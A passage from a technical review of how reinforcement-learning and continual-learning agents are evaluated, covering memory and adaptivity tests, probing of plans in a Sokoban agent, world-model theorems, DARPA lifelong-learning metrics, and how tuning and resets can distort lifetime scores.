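A third test by the same researchers shows how return can hide a failure. In Passive Visual Match, an agent sees a colour, spends a long time in a room where it can collect apples for reward, and finally has to choose the door with the matching colour. In the long versions, Transformer agents earned much higher returns than LSTM agents, mostly by collecting more apples. They chose the right door only slightly more often than the LSTM agents, about a third of the time, which is roughly what guessing would achieve.

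Researchers still use these mazes. *MATE* (2026) makes the active version harder by showing the agent a false sign at the start, so it has to look for the real one.

### Does the agent change its mind everywhere?

Someone who hears that a shop has closed can plan a different route from anywhere in town without first walking to the shop from every street. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test checks whether an agent can do something similar. Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced the test in 2020, and Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022).

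The environment has two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The agent first trains from starting positions everywhere and learns to head mostly for the 4. The researchers then cut that reward to 1 and train the agent only in a small zone around that end point. Leaving the zone ends the episode, so the agent can discover the new reward but gets no practice elsewhere. The researchers regularly pause training to test the agent from starting positions everywhere. To pass, it must head for the 2 from almost everywhere outside the zone.

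Wan and colleagues mostly tested *model-based* methods, which learn to predict their environment and use the predictions to choose better actions. These included PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from images, and several versions of Dyna, an older method that trains on its model's predictions.

| Method | Environment | Passed? | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model, updates values of random states | Grid | Yes | |
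| One-step model, updates value of current state only | Grid | No | Values outside the zone stay the same |
| Two-step model | Grid | No | Predictions assume the old policy |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, memory kept | Robot arm | No | Old experience drowns out the new reward |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, memory cleared | Robot arm | No | Model forgets the rest of the environment |
| Linear Dyna | Car on a hill | No | Plans from inputs that match no real state |
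| Adaptive linear Dyna | Car on a hill | Yes | |
| Dyna with neural networks | Car on a hill | No | Model is out of date or forgets |

The three grid methods performed about equally well before the reward changed, so return on the original task did not show that only one of them would adapt. An agent can do well on one fixed task with a model that is accurate only along the routes the agent takes. After the reward changes, the model has to be accurate everywhere the agent may need a new route.

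Even in this test, return can be misleading unless we compare it with the best possible return. After the change, a method with no model earned more on the grid than the two failed model-based methods. It kept walking to the old end point and collected 1 point, while they mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore judge a method only as adaptive or not, by whether its return is close to the best possible.

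### Reading an agent's plans in Sokoban

PlaNet and DreamerV2 have explicit world models and still failed to plan around a simple change. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found an agent that plans without being given one. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. But the agent earns the same reward whether it solves a puzzle by planning or by a learned rule of thumb, so the researchers had to look inside the network to tell the difference.

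The researchers first guessed that a plan might include, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict these directions from the network's internal activity. The smallest probes each had only 160 adjustable numbers and used only the part of the network corresponding to one square. They predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar classifiers given the board itself. This makes it unlikely that the probes were working out the moves themselves.

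Together, the predictions for all the squares often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked and switch to another. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate as it continued computing.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. If $g$ is the network's activity for a square and $w_k$ is the pattern that a probe associates with direction $k$, the intervention is

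$$g \leftarrow g + w_k$$

The researchers marked squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and added a direction for the start of the long route. The agent had to fill in the rest of the route itself. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random patterns of similar strength.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
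|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random patterns varied widely, but the trained probes worked much better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the plans influence what the agent does. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. But Sokoban suits this method unusually well, because the board and this agent's network are both laid out as grids. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

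### What success at many goals implies

Under certain conditions, we can tell from an agent's abilities alone that it has learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for agents that can pursue many different goals on request. A goal may be a series of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then to the bedroom, or a choice between several series. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest series. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be close to the best possible:

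$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

Here $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate relative to a perfect agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, then someone who can only watch the agent choose actions for different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

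The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the household robot's grip on a wet cup holds 70% of the time, and the robot must grip the cup ten times. Before it starts, it raises its left arm to bet that the grip will hold at most $k$ times, or its right arm to bet that it will hold more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, a perfect agent bets on "more than", which has a 65% chance of success. When $k$ is 7, it bets on "at most", which has a 62% chance. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the grip holds about 70% of the time.

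Ten grips require a goal of depth 21. If the robot's failure rate is 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 15 percentage points of the truth. With 100 grips, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Longer goals can make the estimate as accurate as we like, even if the agent fails often. Rare events are an exception in practice, since an agent can do well on fairly long goals without having learned accurately how likely those events are.

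Richens and colleagues also proved that perfect performance on short-sighted goals, which the agent must achieve with its next action, does not imply this. If the robot chooses a firm grip over a loose one, we learn that the firm grip is more likely to hold, but the same choice would be right whether the two grips held 70% and 40% of the time or 2% and 1%. A high return on a single task doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, because it doesn't show that the agent can pursue other goals.

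The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent sees everything relevant and can get from any state to any other. An unrecoverable fall down the stairs would break the last condition. The agent must also always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

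Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments they can only partly observe. It then holds even for an agent that can't tell any of its states apart. Such an agent only has to know which bet is better, because the goals used in the proof have no time limit and after its first action it can wander at random until it happens to try the right thing. Cifuentes points out that the result no longer holds in general if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the environment. It might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

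The theorem also does not replace all of the other probes. Richens and colleagues stress that it shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities may not show which of two things that change together causes the other, so knowledge of cause and effect would need a separate test.

### Can we trust the answers?

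Researchers' choice of probes can favour the agents or abilities they care about. Khetarpal and colleagues warn that continual-learning researchers often design tasks to suit their own questions, which can bias the results. Osband and colleagues don't claim that bsuite covers even most of the important issues. In the Sokoban study, the researchers decided in advance what a plan would look like, so similar probes could miss planning that takes a different form.

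A test may also measure something other than what its designers intended. Ni and colleagues found that several existing memory tests also required long-term credit assignment, so an agent with a good memory could fail them. Their definitions of memory length and credit assignment length help researchers spot such problems before running a test, but Ni and colleagues had to estimate both lengths by hand.

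These objections are good reasons not to draw broad conclusions from a few probes. But they aren't reasons to prefer return, because somebody has to choose the reward and the test tasks too. Anyone who thinks a probe is unfair can at least see what it was meant to measure and propose a better one.

A network may also contain information that the agent never uses. A linear probe might be able to read the colour of the kettle from the household robot's network, even if the colour has no effect on what the robot does. This is why the interventions in Sokoban matter more than the probes' accuracy. Tests of behaviour, on the other hand, can miss what an agent knows, because, as Richens and colleagues note, it may have an accurate world model but plan badly with it. It therefore helps to use both kinds of test where researchers have access to the network.

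Finally, once a probe is public, developers can build agents to pass it. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) designed a new kind of memory to address the failures that LoCA had exposed. When the agent has a new experience, this memory discards only old experiences from nearby states, so the agent gets rid of outdated rewards without forgetting the rest of the environment. With this memory, a neural-network version of Dyna could adapt, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better.

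Building for the test was useful here because the new memory fixes a real weakness that could also cause trouble elsewhere. But a pass is now weaker evidence that an agent can adapt to changes in general. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as a tool for analysis, not a benchmark. The agent learns which states are near each other by moving at random early in training, which the researchers acknowledge might not work in environments that are hard to explore. A better test of the improved agents would change something else, such as blocking a path instead of cutting a reward.

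The same applies to agents trained directly on probe questions. Khetarpal and colleagues compare such questions to the extra prediction tasks that developers already add to training to help agents learn useful features. A robot that practises predicting collisions may well learn something useful about walls, but to find out, evaluators need to ask it questions it hasn't practised, such as how soon it would hit a chair. They can keep some questions secret or generate new ones, as HackAtari generates new versions of old games.

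Even genuine passes on every probe don't show that any one agent has all the tested abilities if different agents passed different probes. Meinert and colleagues, who list ten properties that a continual learner should have, therefore propose testing many of them together in one agent over a single lifetime.

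## How have several measures been combined to evaluate continual learners?

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, had to measure many abilities at once in its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2018. Five teams built systems that searched houses for objects, recognised objects from drones, drove cars and motorcycles, explored an open world, and played parts of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Their scores had nothing in common, so comparing their average returns made no sense. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) instead defined measures that work for any task, and *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) reported the results.

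Baker and colleagues set three requirements for a lifelong learner. It must keep learning from a changing series of tasks, use what it learns on one task to do better on others, and continue for a long time with limited memory and computing time. A system can meet one requirement and fail another, so they used five measures and no overall score.

### Blocks and task orders

Each test lifetime alternates between *evaluation blocks*, in which the testers switch learning off and test the agent on every task, and *learning blocks*, in which the agent trains on one version of one task. The lifetime starts with an evaluation block, so the results form a performance matrix with an extra row at the top for the scores before training.

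In the *condensed* order, the agent trains on each version of each task once, in a block long enough to master it. In the *dispersed* order, it goes through all the versions three times, in a new random order each time, and the blocks are typically a third as long. The driving system had three tasks with two versions each, giving 6 long blocks or 18 short ones. Total practice is the same in both orders, so comparing them shows how much an agent's results depend on how often its tasks change.

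The teams repeated each test over several lifetimes. Baker and colleagues calculate that estimating a measure to within one standard deviation takes at least 11 lifetimes, and they think 11 is probably too few.

### Five measures and their thresholds

Let $R(n,j)$ be the score on task $j$ in the evaluation block after learning block $n$. *Performance maintenance* compares each later score on a task with the score just after the agent last trained on it:

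$$\text{PM} = \operatorname{mean}_j \, \operatorname{mean}_n \left[R(n,j) - R(m,j)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the last block the agent spent on task $j$, and $n$ runs over the later blocks it spent on other tasks. Agent D reached 0.9 on each household task and then forgot much of what it had learned. Its cup score was 0.2 below its best after the dishwasher training and 0.5 below after the towel training, an average change of −0.35. Its dishwasher score fell by 0.4, so averaging the two tasks gives a performance maintenance of −0.375.

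*Forward transfer* and *backward transfer* use the same ratio:

$$\frac{R(n,j)}{R(n-1,j)}$$

This ratio is called forward transfer if the agent has not yet trained on task $j$, and backward transfer if it has. If D's towel score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while it learns to fetch cups, forward transfer from cups to towels is 0.2/0.1 = 2. D's backward transfer averages 0.63, because learning each new task lowered its scores on the old ones.

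The other two measures compare the agent with a *single-task expert*, an agent trained on one task alone. If $P_k(j)$ is the agent's score on its $k$-th attempt at task $j$ during training, and $E_k(j)$ is the expert's, then *relative performance* is

$$\text{RP}_j = \frac{\sum_k P_k(j)}{\sum_k E_k(j)}$$

*Sample efficiency* also takes into account how soon each of them peaks. If the agent reaches its highest score $P_{\max}$ after $k_P$ attempts, and the expert reaches $E_{\max}$ after $k_E$ attempts,

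$$\text{SE}_j = \frac{P_{\max}}{E_{\max}} \times \frac{k_E}{k_P}$$

If D peaks at 0.9 after 80 attempts at folding towels and the expert peaks at 1.0 after 120, D's sample efficiency is 0.9 × (120/80) = 1.35. But a robot that gets stuck at 0.5 after 40 attempts scores higher, at 0.5 × (120/40) = 1.5, although it folds towels only half as well as the expert. Both scores that use an expert for comparison are averages over tasks.

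A result above the threshold counts as evidence of lifelong learning. The threshold is 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for the other four measures. Baker and colleagues tested whether results were significantly above the threshold. Agent C learned modestly and forgot nothing, but it would fail this test for performance maintenance and backward transfer because its scores of 0 and 1 only equal the thresholds.

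Ratios also behave badly near zero. A rise from 0.02 to 0.20 gives a transfer score of 10, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.68 gives 1.36, although both are gains of 0.18. Baker and colleagues therefore offer an alternative, the *contrast*, which divides the difference between two scores by their sum:

$$\text{contrast}(a,b) = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The formula then gives 0.82 and 0.15 for the two gains, and it still works if the earlier score is zero. They reported ratios anyway because people find them easier to interpret.

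### Results for the five systems

These are the mean results for the last versions of the search and StarCraft 2 systems and the main versions of the others.

| System and task order | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House search | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Drones | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
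| Driving, condensed | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Driving, dispersed | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
| Open-world exploration, condensed | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| StarCraft 2, condensed | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| StarCraft 2, alternating tasks | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

The house-search system got better at tasks it hadn't practised and kept its old skills, but a separate expert for each task would have done better. In the condensed order, the StarCraft 2 system beat the single-task experts and peaked far sooner than they did, but it forgot old skills. The drone system learned to classify images, so its results are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

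Across 18 versions and test settings, forward transfer was significantly above its threshold in 13 and performance maintenance in only 3. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between keeping old knowledge and taking in new knowledge. Their data support this only weakly, because the correlation between the two measures was only 0.06. The thresholds may explain more of the gap, because any forgetting counts against performance maintenance, while a small improvement on a task the agent could barely do is enough to pass the forward transfer threshold.

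The measures were useful for comparing versions of one system. The house-search team also built two image classifiers. The first had a performance maintenance of −0.44 and a sample efficiency of 1.61, and the second had −20.81 and 3.40. The team continued with the first because it forgot much less. The second was designed to learn new tasks quickly, but its forward transfer was exactly 1.00 in every lifetime. This is because the classifier adapts only after it sees examples of a task, and DARPA's measure uses only scores from before practice begins. Continual World's forward transfer covers the whole learning curve, so it could have detected such an advantage.

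Baker and colleagues propose that there may be a trade-off between learning quickly and learning robustly. The two classifiers fit this idea, and across all systems sample efficiency had a weak negative correlation with performance maintenance (−0.25). Baker and colleagues also cite the house-search system, whose performance maintenance rose from −14.0 to 4.4 between its last two versions while its sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83. But the earlier version's sample efficiency had a standard deviation of 1.96, so the fall is poor evidence of a trade-off.

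Performance maintenance and backward transfer both compare old scores with new ones, but their correlation was only 0.33. The highest correlation between any two of the five measures was 0.45, for forward transfer and relative performance. Dropping one of the five would therefore have lost information, although some of the variation between them is noise.

A system's profile also depends on its environment. The exploration team worked in L2Explorer, a three-dimensional world that Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022, *L2Explorer*) built so that testers could control how tasks change. The team also ran the same learning algorithm in its own simpler world, Roundworld. There the algorithm was significantly above all five thresholds, with a performance maintenance of 15 and a relative performance of 5. In L2Explorer it passed only the two transfer tests. Johnson and colleagues warn that when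 two tasks look alike to people, learning one may not help an agent learn the other, so testers can't easily predict how much transfer a set of tasks allows.

### What changed when the tasks came in another order

The driving system earned rewards for making progress in the correct lane and lost points for collisions. Its relative performance fell from 2.49 to 1.85 in the dispersed order, a statistically significant drop. Performance maintenance, backward transfer and sample efficiency were also lower. Baker and colleagues write that all five measures fell, but in their figures forward transfer rose slightly.

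The system still drove badly after a short block, and the team suspected that its safeguards against forgetting were so strong that they preserved this early bad driving. To test this, the team cut the strength of one safeguard to a tenth and repeated 15 dispersed lifetimes.

| Driving system, dispersed order | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
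|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal protection | −2.73 | 9.96 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 7.07 |
| Reduced protection | 0.26 | 9.52 | 1.27 | 2.07 | 3.23 |

With weaker protection against forgetting, the system did better relative to the experts, but its sample efficiency dropped sharply. It also appeared to forget less, though only the changes in relative performance and sample efficiency were significant at the 5% level. An average over tasks at the end of each lifetime could have shown that the weaker protection helped, but not that the system took longer to reach its peak performance.

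*System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns StarCraft 2 tasks in two phases. While "awake" it practises the current task, and while "asleep" it combines new and old skills by replaying stored or artificially generated experience. It beat the experts when tasks came in the condensed order (relative performance 1.17) but not when they alternated (0.91). In an earlier version, starting the sleep phase when the system detected a change, instead of on a fixed schedule, raised performance maintenance from −5.68 to −0.53 in the condensed order but lowered backward transfer from 1.14 to 1.02. Both comparisons are very uncertain. An ordinary learner without sleep phases scored −3.41 for performance maintenance, better than the version with the fixed schedule.

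### The measure of recovery that failed

Baker and colleagues had planned another measure, *performance recovery*. When a task returns after a break, an agent's score often starts below its previous level, and the recovery time is the amount of practice the agent needs to regain that level. They fitted a straight line to an agent's recovery times over its lifetime. If these were 40, 30 and 20 hours, the slope would be −10 hours per return, which would suggest that the agent was learning to adapt faster.

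The measure worked only if agents recovered, and some never did. An agent might recover after 40 hours, then after 30, and then not at all. If the evaluators leave out the missing third time, the slope is still −10, although the agent has got worse. The scores were also so noisy that one lucky attempt could reach the old level, which made it hard to tell when an agent had recovered. Errors in the recovery times caused errors in the slope. A statistical test designed for noisy comparisons might have helped, but it needed too much computing time.

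Two of the remaining five measures depend on similar assumptions. Sample efficiency requires a clear peak in the learning curve, and performance maintenance requires the agent to have learned something by the end of a block. An agent that has learned nothing by then scores 0 because of the floor effect, the same as agent C. Baker and colleagues included such runs in their results, but recommend that future evaluators first check whether the agent reached a minimum score on the task, as Lillo and Cheney's coverage measure does.

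The five measures also leave untested the part of the third requirement that says a lifelong learner should manage with limited resources. The programme had no common measure of memory use or computing time, so a system could pass all five tests by using far more of both than its experts.

### CORA and its common tasks

DARPA's teams shared measures but not tasks, so their results can't show which system learns best. Baker and colleagues stress that this was never the aim. CORA, a benchmark published by Powers and colleagues in 2021, standardises both the measures and the tasks. It has four sets of tasks, drawn from Atari games, Procgen games with automatically generated levels, the dungeon game NetHack, and household chores in a simulated home. The agent goes through the tasks of one set in order and then repeats the sequence.

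CORA reports performance throughout training, forgetting and forward transfer. It measures forgetting as the change in an old task's score while the agent learns one new task. Forward transfer is the change in the score on a task the agent has not practised, compared with an agent that acts at random. Like DARPA's version, it measures only the agent's head start on a new task. None of the three measures compares the agent with a single-task expert, so CORA can't show whether an agent would have learned a task better without training on the other tasks.

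Researchers can compare algorithms directly by running them on the same CORA tasks. The tasks within each set share the same observation and action formats, so one network can handle them all without a separate output for each task. Meinert and colleagues say CORA provides reproducible evidence about forgetting, continued learning and transfer, but it doesn't test most of the other abilities they want in a continual learner.

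### Ten properties in one agent

In their October 2026 review, Meinert and colleagues list ten desirable properties, or *desiderata*.

| Property | What it asks of the agent |
|---|---|
| Uninterrupted online learning | Learn throughout one continuous life, without resets or task labels |
| Stability and plasticity | Keep useful abilities and go on learning |
| Bounded capacity | Stay within fixed limits on storage, network size and computation |
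| Adaptive computation | Use little computation on easy problems and more on hard ones |
| Active sensing | Choose what to observe and how closely |
| Memory and credit | Remember for as long as necessary and link results to much earlier actions |
| Learning without reward | Pick up knowledge before any reward depends on it, and use it later |
| World model | Predict what actions will lead to, and correct the predictions |
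| Trade-offs | Weigh delays, competing goals and rare disasters |
| Concurrent planning | Combine smaller plans, and interrupt and resume them |

Meinert and colleagues call the list "opinionated" and don't regard every item as essential. Earlier lists had five and seven items, and Meinert and colleagues could have merged the last three items in this one. They kept them separate because an agent can fail at each independently. For example, it may correctly predict that a shortcut is risky but give the risk too little weight.

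They rated 19 benchmarks and test methods by which of these properties each one examines. They left bounded capacity, adaptive computation and active sensing out of the table because judging these requires knowing how a system works as well as what it does.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CORA and Continual World | Forgetting, continued learning and transfer | Learning in one uninterrupted life |
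| An experiment in Jelly Bean World | Adapting to recurring changes in one uninterrupted life | Whether old abilities survive |
| T-shaped mazes | Memory and credit assignment | Whether both last in one agent over a long life |
| LoCA | Correcting a world model | Changes other than a local change in reward |
| CompoSuite | Using familiar parts in new combinations | Learning during the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discovering rules and combining them | One life whose consequences carry over between levels |

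Trade-offs have the weakest coverage, with only partial tests of how agents weigh competing goals. None of the 19 benchmarks covers all the listed behaviour in one agent under the conditions of the first property. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that demonstrates all ten properties together. They chose representative benchmarks and did not attempt a complete survey, so these findings do not rule out such an agent.

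One proposed test is a simple game that would measure several of the properties in a single life. The agent walks around a grid, eats coloured beans to keep up its food and water levels, and earns up to one point per step by staying in a moving band of light. A salty bean adds 10 units of food at once and removes 10 units of water ten steps later, so eating it is a good idea mainly when the agent has a water bean to hand. Bean colours vary by region, so the agent has to learn new colours and remember old ones.

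The food and water levels start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step, so an agent that eats no beans has 1,000 steps before it starts losing points to a shortage. Learning about beans during that time doesn't immediately save it any points, because there is no shortage yet. When the first shortage comes, evaluators can record which bean the agent eats and how quickly it recovers. Meinert and colleagues would report light, shortages, recovery times and other results separately, because total reward would mix them.

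When the review appeared, people could play the game, but it had not yet been run on artificial agents, and the length of a test was still undecided. The game therefore remains a proposal, and nobody knows how well its measurements separate good continual learners from poor ones. According to the review, a large enough agent based on a language model could probably win with what it already knew, which would be poor evidence of continual learning.

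### What a profile costs

A profile of scores ranks one agent above another only if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This becomes rarer as the number of measures grows. If two agents are equally likely to come out ahead on each measure, independently and without ties, the chance that one of them wins on all of $k$ measures is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

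If measures are independent and two agents are equally likely to be better on each, the chance that one agent is better on all of them is 1 in 16 with five measures and 1 in 512 with ten. Real measures are partly correlated, so this should happen somewhat more often, but most comparisons will still have no clear winner. In the driving system, for example, reduced protection was better on three measures and normal protection on two.

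Someone who has to choose a version could combine the measures into a weighted average, but that brings back a single number, and the winner depends on the weights. If only relative performance and sample efficiency are averaged, with equal weights, normal protection wins by 4.32 to 2.65. Reduced protection wins only if relative performance gets more than about 88% of the weight, largely because the sample efficiency figures are much larger. If we average the logarithms of the scores instead, so that doubling either score counts equally, the required weight drops to about 74%. Neither method is more correct. Counting how many thresholds a system passes doesn't avoid the problem, because it weights every measure equally and ignores how far each result is from its threshold.

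This is a fair objection to using profiles as leaderboards, and a developer who can ship only one robot must weigh the measures against each other somehow. But the right weights depend on the job. A delivery company that changes its robots' routes every week may care most about fast learning, while a hospital needs its robots to keep the skills they have. Each buyer can apply its own priorities to a profile, but not to a weighted total published alone.

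Meinert and colleagues point out that some preferences involve thresholds that no weighted sum can express. For example, the hospital might reject any robot whose performance maintenance is below −1 and then choose the fastest learner among the rest. In a weighted sum, a robot could make up for any amount of forgetting by learning fast enough.

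## Which test conditions make a lifetime score misleading?

Suppose a designer tests 1,000 combinations of settings for the household robot's learning algorithm, each for a year in the same flat, and publishes the results of the best one. That robot may have earned a high return and forgotten nothing, but a buyer can't expect the same from a new robot in another flat. The designer chose the settings after seeing how the whole year turned out, which a robot with only one life can't do.

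Return, forgetting and transfer scores all have this problem, because they measure how well the agent did under the test conditions, including any help it got from those conditions.

### Choosing settings with hindsight

An algorithm's settings, or *hyperparameters*, include how far each update changes the network (the learning rate), how often the agent tries random actions, and how much past experience it stores. DQN has more than 14 hyperparameters. Researchers commonly choose their values by *lifetime tuning*. On Atari, for example, they may train agents with each candidate setting for 200 million frames, then report the best candidate's results over the same number of frames.

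*Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi et al., 2025) argues that lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual learning. In its experiments, standard algorithms did as well as those designed for continual learning when tuned over whole lifetimes, but did worse when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime. Lifetime tuning had therefore hidden the difference that such experiments are supposed to measure.

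They had introduced their alternative a year earlier, in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If a lifetime lasts $n$ steps, the designer may run each candidate for only

$$n_{\text{tune}} = \left\lfloor \frac{k}{100}\, n \right\rfloor$$

steps. The designer then fixes the best candidate's settings and runs new agents with them for all $n$ steps. With $k = 1$, a robot built to last a year gets a trial of about three and a half days per candidate.

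They tested DQN in three environments and SAC, an algorithm suited to continuous movements, in a fourth.

| Environment | Lifetime in steps | Tuned on | What changes | Result of limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch (DQN): catch falling objects with a paddle | 10 million | 1% | Two parts of the observation swap places every 10,000 steps | Good at first, then collapses |
| Cart-pole (DQN): balance a pole on a cart | 10 million | 1% | Nothing | Good at first, then collapses |
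| Jelly Bean World (DQN): collect items on an endless grid | 1.5 million | 20% | Some items switch between good and bad every 150,000 steps | Better than default settings at first, worse over the lifetime |
| Four-legged robot (SAC) | 1 million | 1% | The task switches from walking to running halfway | Learns to walk sooner than with default settings, then hardly learns to run |

The cart-pole result is the most informative because nothing in that environment changes, so meeting something new can't explain the agent's failure. Short trials favour settings that learn fast, even if those settings are unstable later. In Catch, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate chosen by tuning on the full lifetime. When Mesbahi and colleagues raised $k$, the percentage of the lifetime used for tuning, in steps from 1 to 100, DQN's performance in Catch and cart-pole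 generally improved.

The walking robot is weaker evidence because its tuning phase contained no running, and the settings it was compared with came from earlier research, not from lifetime tuning.

Methods meant to preserve plasticity usually helped under limited tuning, but none was best in every setting. Layer normalisation, which keeps the activity of a network's units on a steady scale, worked consistently well in cart-pole but did worse than plain DQN for part of the run in Jelly Bean World. A penalty on weights that move far from their starting values was the most effective method in Jelly Bean World, but it made SAC perform worse.

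The ranking also depends on $k$. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, 2024), the master's thesis that extends this work, reports that layer normalisation did fairly well in Jelly Bean World after tuning on 1% of the lifetime but poorly after tuning on 20%. When settings are nearly tied, more tuning data can even lead to a worse choice. In cart-pole, one plasticity method did worse over the full lifetime after tuning on 10% than after tuning on 5%. In the 10% trial, the selected settings scored 0.9942, while the settings that did better over the full lifetime scored 0.9926.

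K-percent tuning limits the length of each trial but not the number of trials. The settings listed for DQN in Catch allow 960 combinations. Running each combination with ten seeds, for 100,000 steps per seed, would take 960 million steps, or 96 full lifetimes. The experimenter must also choose $k$, and may know when the environment will change when choosing it. In Jelly Bean World, Mesbahi and colleagues chose 20% so that the agent would experience both versions of the rewards exactly once.

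Lifetime tuning is sometimes fair. A manufacturer with years of records from thousands of robots in similar homes can reasonably use those records to choose settings for the next model. But the resulting score is evidence of how the robot would perform in similar homes, and only weak evidence of how it would cope somewhere unfamiliar.

Another approach is to use a method with no settings to tune. *Fast TRAC* (Muppidi, Zhang and Yang) presents one for updating networks in lifelong learning that also needs no advance knowledge of what will change.

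### Resets that undo mistakes

If the fetching robot gets stuck behind the sofa, the reset at the end of the episode frees it. With resets, an agent therefore has less need to avoid mistakes that are hard to undo, or to recover from the ones it makes.

In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this help can make. Their software, AgarCL, is based on the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating food pellets and smaller cells. The full game never resets. The researchers also built small practice games. Six of these involve only collecting pellets, and the researchers ran each of the six both with and without resets. They tuned every algorithm separately for each version, so settings carried over from the other version can't explain the differences.

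| Practice game | Resets | DQN | PPO | SAC | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets along a square path | Yes | 642 | 605 | 546 | 700 |
| | No | 619 | 335 | 419 | 700 |
| Same path, but the cell gradually shrinks | Yes | 382 | 398 | 285 | 682 |
| | No | 0 | 0 | 2 | 682 |
| Scattered pellets, and the cell gradually shrinks | Yes | 214 | 650 | 16 | 1,600 |
| | No | 132 | 4,018 | 0 | 7,215 |

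In the second game, PPO scored highest of the three algorithms when the test used resets, but scored nothing without them. An agent that strayed from the path lost sight of the pellets and struggled to find its way back. With resets, it returned to the start every 500 steps, so an episodic test would have shown PPO's score of 398 but not its inability to recover.

Removing resets doesn't always lower scores. In the third game, PPO's score rose from 41% to 56% of the human score, perhaps because pellets are all around, so an agent in the wrong place can still see food. DQN's score fell from 13% to 2%. Halving the number of pellets in the version without resets cut PPO's score from 4,018 to 144, so its success depended on plentiful food.

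Evaluators can withhold this help by running one uninterrupted life in which the results of every action persist. AgarCL comes close to this. When a larger cell eats the agent's cell, the agent starts again with a small one, but the rival keeps the mass it gained. The new cell is still a partial rescue, which a robot that had fallen down the stairs wouldn't get. When somebody occasionally has to step in during tests with real robots, evaluators can count the rescues and report them next to the return.

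### Signals that announce a new task

Continual World gave its agents a new output layer for every task. Meinert and colleagues point out that a signal like this can provide both the identity of the task and the boundary between tasks. The agent can use the identity to choose a behaviour, and the learning algorithm can use the boundary to determine when to store what it has learned. Without this information, the agent has to detect that something has changed and work out whether it has met the new situation before.

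A test that withholds labels can still allow instructions. The owner can ask the household robot to fetch a cup, because the request describes a result the owner wants. A label would be a message to the robot's learning software that "task 3" has begun.

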